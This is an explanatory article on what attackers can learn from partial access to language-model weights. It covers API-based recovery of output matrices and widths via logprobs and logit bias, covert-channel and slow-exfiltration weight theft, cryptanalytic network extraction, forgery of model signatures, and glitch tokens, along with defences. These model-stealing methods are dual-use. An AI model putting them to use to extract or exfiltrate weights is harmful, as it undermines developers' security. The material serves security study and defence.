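# What Partial Access to a Model's Weights Lets an Attacker Do

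## Which parts of a model can get out, and how?

Partial access to an AI model means having some but not all of its weights, exactly or approximately. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and RAND, an American policy research institute, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. The program that does arithmetic with them is short by comparison and similar across models. Anyone with all the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove its refusals without being monitored, so the companies behind the strongest models keep their weights secret.

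A model's weights are divided into blocks with different functions, and one block can be public while the rest stay on the developer's servers. What someone can do with a block depends a good deal on which one it is.

### One token's path

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. gpt-oss-120b is a convenient example because it is open-weight (anyone can download its weights) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions. The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens.

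Suppose the text so far is "The boat drifted down the river" and "river" is a single token. The model first looks up the token in the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. The row for "river" is a list of 2,880 numbers and is the same in every sentence. Training barely changes the rows of tokens that rarely appear in the training data, and the model handles those tokens badly. Researchers call them glitch tokens.

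The list then passes through 36 layers, and each one adds a correction to it. The first half of a layer, attention, mixes in information from earlier positions, so the list for "river" comes to reflect the boat and the drifting. The second half, a feed-forward block, works on each position separately. In gpt-oss-120b this block consists of 128 parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token. The list stays 2,880 numbers long throughout, and this length is called the model's hidden dimension, or width.

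What comes out of the last layer is the hidden state for that position, the list from which the model predicts the next token. The output matrix does the predicting. It too has one row per vocabulary entry. Multiplying a row by the hidden state, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's raw score, its logit. (Papers also call this matrix the embedding projection matrix, the unembedding matrix or lm_head.) A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The logarithm of such a probability is a logprob, which some companies return to paying customers alongside the text. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the whole calculation in one line:

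p = softmax(W · g(x))

Here x is the text so far, g is everything up to the hidden state, and W is the output matrix. Software then picks a token according to p, appends it to the text and starts again.

All 201,088 scores are computed from only 2,880 numbers, which makes the output matrix the part of a language model that outsiders can infer most easily.

### Pictures and add-ons

gpt-oss-120b takes only text. A model that also accepts pictures usually has two more parts in front. The first is an image encoder, a separate network that cuts the picture into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers again). Its vectors are often the wrong length for the language model, so a small module, the connector, converts them. Papers tend to call it a projector. From there on the layers treat the converted vectors much as if they had come out of the embedding matrix. Encoders for sound work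 on the same plan, and there are text encoders too, which image generators use to take in a written description.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a large model's behaviour without replacing its own weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's weight matrices. For a 2,880 by 2,880 matrix, which has about 8.3 million entries, the thin matrices might be 2,880 by 16 and 16 by 2,880. Together they have 92,160 entries, about 1% as many. People store and share adapters as separate files, so an adapter can easily get out without the model it modifies.

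### How small a part can be

The output matrix of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 × 2,880 entries, or about 579 million, which is roughly 0.5% of the model's 116.8 billion weights. The embedding matrix has the same shape.

| Part of gpt-oss-120b | Weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | 0.58 billion | 0.5% |
| Attention, all 36 layers | 0.96 billion | 0.8% |
| Feed-forward blocks, all 36 layers | 114.71 billion | 98.2% |
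| Output matrix | 0.58 billion | 0.5% |

An average layer has about 3.2 billion weights, more than five times as many as the output matrix. At two bytes per weight, the output matrix would take up about 1.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone.

A matrix's share of the weights is a crude measure of its importance, however. The router picks four experts out of 128, so most of the feed-forward weights are unused for any given token, and only about 5.1 billion weights are used. The output matrix is used for every token and makes up about 11% of those 5.1 billion.

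### Black, grey and white boxes

Security researchers sort attackers by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, an attacker gets only the model's answers, through a chat window or an API, the interface other programs use to send requests. With white-box access, the attacker has all the weights and can therefore calculate how any small change to the input would change the output. With grey-box access, the attacker gets the answers and some of the internals, though authors use the term for quite different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who holds a product's image encoder has grey-box access if they can also send the product questions, but none of the labels fits well if they have no account.

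Policy discussions tend to overlook partial access to weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven release options, from models that no outsider can use, through hosted apps, APIs and fine-tuning by API (further training on a customer's own data), to downloadable weights and finally weights with all code and data. The list is only illustrative, but none of its options covers releasing only part of a model's weights, which developers often do.

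### How parts get out

Most often, the developer publishes the part. OpenAI did this with CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A developer can also use staged release, making a model or its parts available to progressively wider groups with checks in between. Some releases are borderline cases of partial access. Along with gpt-oss, OpenAI published the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and extends the tokenizer used by the closed models GPT-4o and o4-mini. A tokenizer contains no weights, but this one shows which tokens most rows of those closed models' embedding matrices represent.

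Once a part is public, other companies build it into closed products. NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and images, has described how it developed its image generator from Stable Diffusion, a public model that uses CLIP's text encoder. Among other changes, NovelAI took the encoder's output from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Customers could not download NovelAI's generator, but they could download the encoder it started from. This kind of exposure involves no leak, and nobody can reverse it because published weights stay in circulation after the original page comes down.

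Developers also build private models on top of whole public ones. The French developer Mistral built a private model for early customers on top of Meta's Llama 2, The Decoder reported.

Part of a model can leak through its API even if the developer hasn't published any weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, from ordinary API answers for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs.

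A model that runs on a phone or a camera puts its weights physically in the user's hands, so some developers keep a few layers in protected hardware. The hardware can leak too. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on wireless devices that contain AI chips. A malicious circuit in the device hid the weights in its normal radio traffic, and a second device nearby collected them bit by bit until it had them all. The method worked on four models of different types and sizes, but only in a laboratory, and it relies on the strong assumption that somebody has already tampered with the chip. Because the weights arrive gradually, an eavesdropper who had to stop early would still have part of the model.

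Then there is theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Several security failures at AI companies became public in 2026, and the accounts of them do not show weights leaving either:

- In March, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).
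- In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a handful of people in a private chat group had used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission, partly because one of them was a contractor. That gave them black-box access.
- In July, intruders at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.
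- In October, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, as Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported.

Smaller companies have fared worse. Anlatan, the owner of NovelAI, complained to the code-hosting site GitHub that a user was distributing its "model and development code" and linking to leaked copies of its software. The complaint is the company's own account and doesn't include how the files first got out, but it strongly suggests that a proprietary model was circulating. A private model from Mistral also leaked. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Neither incident required the kind of data-centre break-in that security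 planners worry about most.

In both cases the whole model seems to have got out. A thief is more likely to get only part of a model when the theft has to be slow. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an intruder who has reached the server but must send the weights out over the network without attracting attention, which could take months. If the defenders notice halfway through, the intruder keeps the weights already sent. Brown and colleagues assume that these are worth far less than the complete model. That seems right for running the model, since a network with half its layers missing produces nonsense, but it may not hold for other uses of the stolen weights.

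### Exact copies, approximate copies and imitations

Whoever downloads a public encoder has an exact copy, identical to the last digit. Recovery from outside rarely gives that. In the case of the output matrix there is a mathematical obstacle, because an outsider observes only the product of the matrix W and a hidden state h. For any invertible matrix G,

W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

so W and W · G account for the observed scores equally well, provided that the hidden states change to match. Researchers say that they have recovered the matrix "up to symmetries". The result still gives away the model's width and much about how its tokens relate to one another. It would not work if someone simply plugged it into the original model, whose hidden states are in the untransformed form.

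Other copies are approximate because somebody has rounded the weights. Developers routinely do this to save memory, and call it quantisation. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits per weight. The leaked Mistral model was a quantised copy, and in early tests by hobbyists it still matched or beat the best model Mistral had published at the time.

Brown and colleagues rounded much further. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight, a sixteenth of its original size, and then repaired it by training it on about 0.01% as much text as the original training had used. It lost 1.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Random weights that went through the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but the evidence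 for this is weaker. They measured how far the rounded weights drift from the originals and did not run the shrunken model to test its abilities.

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The new model may behave much like the original without sharing any of its weights, so distillation differs from stealing weights, although news reports often call it theft. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Carlini and colleagues use an older distinction between accuracy, which means doing as well as the original on some kind of task, and fidelity, which means giving nearly the same output on every input. Distillation mostly achieves accuracy, and often only in part.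 Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from query access alone typically fall well short of the original.

An attacker can also distil a single component. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes sending text to the commercial embedding models of OpenAI and Cohere, which are encoders that turn passages into vectors for search engines, and training new models to return similar vectors. The paper points out that an adversary could use the imitation to write passages that rank too high in search results, expecting them to rank high under the original too. This relies on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also works on another, and transfer is not guaranteed. If the product runs on a public encoder that its developer left unchanged, the attacker can download that encoder and compute its response exactly.

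## How much of a model can be recovered through its API?

Researchers have recovered the width of a large commercial language model exactly and its output matrix almost exactly, but only while the API exposed enough of the model's scores. Nobody has published a way to recover the layers beneath the output matrix. Researchers have also used different mathematics to extract whole networks weight by weight, but those networks were small and were not language models.

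### Four scores from two numbers

Imagine a language model with a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, and a hidden state of only two numbers. Its output matrix has one row of two numbers for each token:

| Token | Row of the output matrix |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) |
| D | (2, −1) |

Suppose the hidden state for one text is (1, 2). Multiplying each row by this state gives the logits (1, 2, 3, 0). A second text with hidden state (3, 1) gives (3, 1, 4, 5), and a third with hidden state (1, −3) gives (1, −3, −2, 5).

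An outsider who sees only these three answers can spot that the third is the second minus twice the first:

(3, 1, 4, 5) − 2 · (1, 2, 3, 0) = (1, −3, −2, 5)

The same rule holds for the hidden states, since (3, 1) − 2 · (1, 2) = (1, −3), and multiplying by a fixed matrix preserves it. Any further hidden state is also a combination of the first two, because each hidden state has only two numbers. So the model's answer to any text is a combination of the first two answers. C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and D's equals twice A's minus B's, so the answer (1, 0, 0, 0) can never occur.

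Each answer consists of four logits, which are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and all of this model's answers lie on a plane. The outsider finds that the first two answers are linearly independent and that every later one is a linear combination of them, and concludes that the model's width is two.

Real models differ only in size. Each answer from gpt-oss-120b is a list of 201,088 logits computed from a hidden state of 2,880 numbers, so the answers span at most 2,880 dimensions. Once an attacker has collected 2,880 independent answers, every further answer is a combination of those. The maximum number of independent answers, called the rank, equals the width of the hidden state unless the model leaves some of its directions unused, in which case the rank is lower.

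In practice, computers round the logits, so a redundant answer is never an exact combination of the others. Researchers instead measure how much the answers vary in each direction and look for where the variation drops sharply to the level of rounding noise. APIs also return logprobs, which stay the same when the same amount is added to every logit. For example, the logits (11, 12, 13, 10) and (1, 2, 3, 0) give the same probabilities. Logprobs therefore leave one number per answer unknown, which changes the count of dimensions by at most one.

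### Why the matrix comes back transformed

The toy model's answers also contain its output matrix, after a fashion. Write the first two answers side by side as columns and read across:

| Token | True row | Row read off the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| B | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| D | (2, −1) | (0, 5) |

The matrix in the right-hand column works as an output matrix. Paired with the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, 1), it gives the same three answers as the true matrix does with its own hidden states. It equals the true matrix multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, which is the ambiguity described in the previous section.

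The multiplication preserves some properties, such as C's row being the sum of A's and B's, but not lengths or angles. The true rows of A and B are at right angles, and the recovered ones are not.

Collecting more answers would not remove the ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues proved that it remains for a complete transformer, because its earlier layers can always be adjusted to match a different output matrix. Real transformers also rescale their hidden states to a standard length, which rules out most of these adjustments but leaves rotations and reflections. An attacker can narrow the ambiguity that far, but the computation required grows steeply with the model's width.

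### Tests on open and closed models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models, where they could check the results against the published weights. To score a recovered matrix, they found the transformation that brought it closest to the true one and measured the typical difference between their entries. An attacker could not score a recovered matrix this way without the true one.

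| Model | Width | Measured width | Typical error per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A matrix of random starting weights would be off by about 0.02 per entry, between 33 and 670 times as much.

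For GPT-2 Small, the method found a width of 757 instead of the nominal 768. When the researchers ran 10,000 inputs through the model and examined its hidden states directly, they also found variation in only 757 directions. Higher numerical precision showed that the model used all 768, but the other 11 contributed so little that ordinary rounding hid them. The method therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which may be slightly less than its nominal width.

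They then turned to five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. No commercial API returned the full list of logits, but many returned the logprobs of the few most likely tokens. Some also offered logit bias, which raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Together, these options exposed enough scores to reconstruct the rest.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
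|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The typical error in the recovered matrix was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, again after alignment.

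The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix, which is the estimate for the instruct version. Recovering the 1106 version's matrix would have cost four times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, because the researchers chose not to recover the matrices of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure.

OpenAI gave permission before the work began, and the researchers could get permission for only these five production models. They deleted all the data afterwards. OpenAI had already retired the three smaller models, so publishing their widths did no harm. It asked the researchers to keep the gpt-3.5-turbo widths secret, although Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, had independently found the same constraint and estimated the width at about 4,096.

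Carlini and colleagues say they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. The mathematics was already available, and two convenience features made the attack practical.

### What it costs to close the gap

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias, but customers have legitimate uses for it, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format or imitating fine-tuning without paying for it. A block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores, would keep some of these uses and still stop the attack.

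A developer could also redesign the model to prevent the attack, which depends on a short hidden state feeding directly into a long list of logits. If the last layer became two layers with a nonlinear function between them, and the middle stage were at least as long as the vocabulary, the logits would no longer lie in a small subspace. But for gpt-oss-120b, the second layer would need at least 201,088 × 201,088 weights, or about 40 billion, a third of the model's current total.

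Carlini and colleagues also describe an easier way to mislead the attacker about the width. The developer adds extra columns to the output matrix and feeds them random noise, with values too small to affect the predictions much but large enough to look real. They made GPT-2 Small, whose true width is 768, look 1,024 wide.

Adding enough noise to the logits also defends against the attack, but makes the answers less useful. The rounding that developers already do to save memory does not add enough noise. Storing LLaMA 7B at 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16 made no meaningful difference to the attack.

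Limiting how many logit-bias requests a customer may make about one text creates several problems. The limit must not depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The company would have to record every customer's requests and pool those records to catch people who open many accounts, which creates a privacy risk. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests has performed poorly against attackers who know about it.

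Google and OpenAI restricted the use of logit bias and logprobs together, a compromise the researchers had suggested. An attacker learns much less from either option alone, and the attack costs about a tenth as much with both. The researchers had notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A user soon reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. Around the same time, OpenAI raised the number of logprobs it returned from 5 to 20, according to a post in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*.

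Anthropic had nothing to fix, because its API had never offered logit bias.

### What the main APIs expose now

Companies have continued to withdraw these options, especially for their newest models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, needed logprobs to measure how confident a model was when it graded other models' work, and listed which models still returned them.

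| Model | Released | Logprobs available? | Most tokens listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
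| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

The list ends one generation before the models that OpenAI and Google now sell. The trend away from offering logprobs is fairly clear, but it can reverse, as OpenAI showed by partly restoring them with GPT-5.2.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have the tightest restrictions. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed logprobs and logit bias among the options that reasoning models do not support. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quoted an error message to the same effect for GPT-5-series models.

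*Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists the APIs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as returning up to 20 logprobs per token, which is hard to reconcile with Hsiao's model-by-model list. Hsiao's list is the better guide, because the 2026 list follows each API's documentation, and an API may accept a setting that its newest models reject. *Echoes within the Reasoning* also lists vLLM, a popular program that companies use to run models on their own servers and that can return logprobs in OpenAI's format. A company that serves a private model this way must decide for itself what to expose.

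Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, describe the norm among commercial providers as stricter still, with no logit bias and a logprob only for the token the model chose. GPT-5.4 allows more access than this in the right configuration, but these limits are a sensible worst case for an attacker, and they tested how much an attacker could still learn about a model under them.

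The researchers used 32 open models that they ran themselves, with between 135 million and 30 billion weights. They estimated each model's width from single logprobs, with an average error of 23%. The estimate was exact for four models and within 10% for twelve, but off by half or more for some of the others. By also timing the responses, they estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights. For models with at least 3 billion weights, these estimates were off by about 50% on average, even when the researchers supplied the true width.

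The timing method gives a much weaker result than the 2024 attack and costs far more. Estimating width to within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack would have needed, typically about 400 billion in total. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, compared with $200 to learn the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The method recovers no weights. It has also not been tested on a commercial service, where mixed hardware and shifting load would probably make it perform worse. The restrictions seem to have worked, in that an outsider can now learn only a model's approximate size, and at a high price.

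A model's rough size may be impossible to hide. Ellis and colleagues cite Li (2026), who estimates the number of weights using only a model's text output. Li asks the model about obscure facts and infers its size from how many it answers correctly, since memorising facts takes up space in the weights.

Logprobs can also reveal small implementation details. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's logits from a single API response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. An attacker learns little from this, but the companies didn't mean to publish it.

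The opposite combination, logit bias without any logprobs, deserves more caution. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered a small model's complete output matrix, up to the usual transformation, by observing only which tokens it chose. Softmax gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit, so earlier methods of this kind could not distinguish (1, 2, 3, 0) from (11, 12, 13, 10). Chen and Gong showed that floating-point rounding reveals the constant, because numbers of different sizes round differently.

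The recovered matrix had 512 rows of 64 numbers, and gpt-oss-120b's is nearly 18,000 times larger. The paper did test for the underlying leak on larger models and in three widely used serving programs, including vLLM, where it appeared on all 128 test inputs. The attack needs logit bias, a model that always picks its top-scoring token, and scores that stay the same when a request is repeated. As a fix, the paper proposes that the server subtract the largest logit from all the others before applying the customer's bias. In its experiments, this removed every difference the attack relied on and did not change the tokens chosen.

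### Why the attack stops at one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the output matrix, because every earlier layer contains nonlinear functions. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 + (−1)) is 0. So if one input to such a layer is a combination of two others, its output need not be the same combination of their outputs, and the argument from the toy model no longer holds.

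The earlier layers also lack the mismatch between input and output lengths that exposes the output matrix. Each takes in and passes on a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, so counting dimensions would reveal nothing new even if an outsider could see those numbers.

Carlini and colleagues wrote that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning the stolen layer. Its width gives a rough idea of the model's total size, and they thought the matrix might improve other attacks, but they left that to later work. They also left open whether stealing a layer is any more dangerous than distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. Distillation looks like the bigger worry for a company deciding how much effort to put into preventing this kind of theft. The result mattered mainly because it proved that an outsider could extract exact weights from a deployed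 commercial model, which most researchers, including Carlini and colleagues, had dismissed as impractical.

### Extracting small networks whole

A separate line of research, much of it by cryptographers, recovers complete networks. It began with networks that contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, and it exploits the fact that such networks are piecewise linear.

A network with one input, x, and a single neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2) outputs 0 until x reaches 2, then rises in a straight line. The position of this kink and the change in slope there reveal the neuron's weights. A larger network has many kinks, each from a particular neuron. An outsider who can submit any input and read the exact output can get enough information from the kinks to reconstruct the neurons, starting from the first layer.

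An attacker can't tell from a kink alone which side of it the neuron is active on. ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(2 − x) both have a kink at x = 2, and they differ only by the straight line x − 2. Each neuron therefore has two possible signs, and a layer with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of signs, about 10³⁰.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes how methods for recovering a network's weights have improved. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered the weights without their signs in a manageable number of queries. They had to find the signs by guessing, which takes exponential time because every extra neuron doubles the work. Later researchers found the signs in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly with the network's size.

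Researchers then made the task harder by assuming that the attacker sees only a label, such as "dog" or "car", and none of the scores behind it. The first attack under this assumption, in 2024, took exponential time. A later attack, based on the shape of the boundaries between labels, was claimed to take polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo questioned that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). In September 2026, *Normal Alignment* reported a method that recovers all the signs exactly, from labels alone, in polynomial time.

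A polynomial-time attack can still be slow. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* quotes a warning that one such method would need weeks of computation without further optimisation. As of August 2026, extraction from labels alone also remained an open problem for some ordinary designs, such as image networks that use max-pooling, a standard step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. The known attacks on these networks needed the raw scores.

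Carlini and colleagues gave several reasons why these attacks did not transfer to production language models. The attacks locate a kink by changing the input slightly, but a language model accepts only whole tokens, so an attacker cannot try an input between "river" and "rivers". Its feed-forward blocks generally use smoother functions than ReLU, which have no sharp kinks. Attention and normalisation multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, so the model is no longer made of linear pieces. The attacks also need very precise outputs, and the API rounds them. Finally, a commercial model is orders of magnitude larger than anything researchers had extracted. As an example of what the field had been studying, Carlini and colleagues cited a network with three layers and 100 neurons.

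Cryptographers have been working on some of these obstacles. The references in *Normal Alignment* include work on activation functions other than ReLU, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses another weakness, the usual assumption that the attacker already knows the number of layers and neurons. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines exact recovery with training on the network's outputs. None of these papers extracts a transformer, and attackers would still be restricted to whole tokens even if the other obstacles were overcome.

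## What does the embedding or output matrix reveal on its own?

Researchers have used the embedding and output matrices to tell which model produced an answer, to find tokens that a model handles badly and, less reliably, to work out what text a model was trained on. Neither matrix can generate text by itself.

### Telling models apart by their answers

In the previous section's four-token model, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and D's equals twice A's minus B's. Suppose that in a second model, C's logit equals A's minus B's, and D's equals A's plus twice B's. The logits (1, 2, −1, 5) fit the second model and cannot have come from the first. Anyone who has worked out these rules from earlier outputs can check this without the prompt or either model's weights.

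These rules are a model's linear signature, and in a real model they are close to unique. The outputs of gpt-oss-120b fill only 2,880 of 201,088 dimensions, so another model's output would almost never fall among them by accident. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Pythia-70M, a small open model whose developers published checkpoints saved during training. An output from one checkpoint fit that checkpoint's signature, but not the signatures of the checkpoints just before and after it or of any similar model.

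"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" estimates the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 complete output vectors. The variation in these vectors dropped to noise between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions, which would normally be the model's width. But developers usually choose powers of two, so the paper suggests a width of 4,096 and attributes the excess to corrupted vectors. Each corrupted vector can add a dimension, so 504 of them would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. The paper's guess that the model has about 7 billion weights is weaker still, because mixture-of-experts models can have far more weights at the same width.

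A customer could use the signature to detect changes that a company has not announced. The customer sends the same text before and after a suspected update and compares the results:

| What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the scores nor the signature | No update |
| The scores only | New hidden instructions, or retraining that left the output matrix alone |
| The signature, by a small structured amount | A LoRA adapter on the output matrix |
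| The whole signature | Full retraining |

The adapter row is only a proposal, because Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient way to test for it. An adapter that modifies only earlier layers would also leave the signature unchanged.

The same check could expose a company that sells someone else's open model in breach of its licence, even if the company adds hidden instructions to disguise the model. A failed match is only weak evidence that the models differ, because slightly retraining the output matrix would break the match.

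Linear signatures are also easy to fake. Someone who knows the four-token model's rules can pick 7 for A and 7 for B, fill in 14 and 7 for the other two tokens, and present an answer the model never gave.

### A signature that is hard to forge

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use a further constraint in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. It comes from normalisation, which rescales hidden states to a standard length. If the four-token model rescaled its hidden states to length 1, they would all lie on a circle. The state (0.6, 0.8) would be possible, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (0.5, 0.5) would not.

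The output matrix stretches this circle into an ellipse. The state (0.6, 0.8) gives the answer (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4), which lies on the ellipse. The answer (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) satisfies both linear rules but falls inside the ellipse, so it must be a fake. In a real model, the circle becomes a sphere in thousands of dimensions, and the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid of the same dimension.

The researchers tested this on the open models Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. To make the test harder, they first adjusted each model's answers to obey the other models' linear rules. The answers were still closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the copy saved just before it. The method needs only one answer, if that answer includes the scores of all the tokens.

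A forger who lacks the weights has to work out the ellipse from genuine answers. In two dimensions, an ellipse has five unknowns, two for its centre and three for its shape, so five answers are enough. For a model of width d, there are d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, so at gpt-oss-120b's width a forger needs about 4.2 million answers, compared with 2,880 for the linear signature.

Each answer also takes more requests as the width grows, because APIs return only a few scores at a time. The total bill therefore grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. At September 2025 prices, the estimates were:

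| Model | Assumed width | Answers needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger then has to fit an ellipse to the answers. This means solving n equations with n unknowns, which takes about n³ steps. Since n grows with the square of the width, the time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes the fitting 64 times slower. The researchers timed the calculation for widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion weights. They warn that this estimate is rough, since a width of 8,192 takes about a billion times as long as a width of 256.

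Small models have no such protection. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with a width of 64 fairly accurately. When they tried larger models, approximate methods lost too much accuracy and graphics chips did not have enough memory. However, they could not rule out a faster method, and difficulty that grows with the sixth power of the model's width is far weaker protection than modern cryptography provides. They therefore call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

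If the last layer leaks, an attacker can use the output matrix and the few thousand parameters of the normalisation step to produce valid answers at will, without fitting anything.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest using the ellipse as a secret key. Suppose the law required AI companies to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the company denied producing it, the third party could check whether the answer's scores lay on the company's ellipse. A dishonest user could still splice together genuine scores from different conversations, so the third party would need other evidence, such as the company's records.

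Both kinds of signature require scores for more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. Since companies restricted logprobs and logit bias, outsiders can no longer check these signatures on the newest commercial models by any published method.

### Glitch tokens

Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token. It might merge "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". It stops when the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

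The developer then trains the model, often on different text from the sample used to build the tokenizer. A string that is common in the sample but almost absent from the training text becomes a glitch token. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in GPT-2's vocabulary and caused several later models to respond erratically.

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo showed how to find such tokens from a model's weights. Training updates a row of the embedding matrix only when its token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Rows that training never updates therefore shrink towards zero, and their norm, or length, gives them away. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)

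The output matrix needs a different test. The model scores every token at every step, and training lowers the scores of tokens that are never the right answer. This pushes those tokens' rows the same way, so the rows end up pointing in similar directions.

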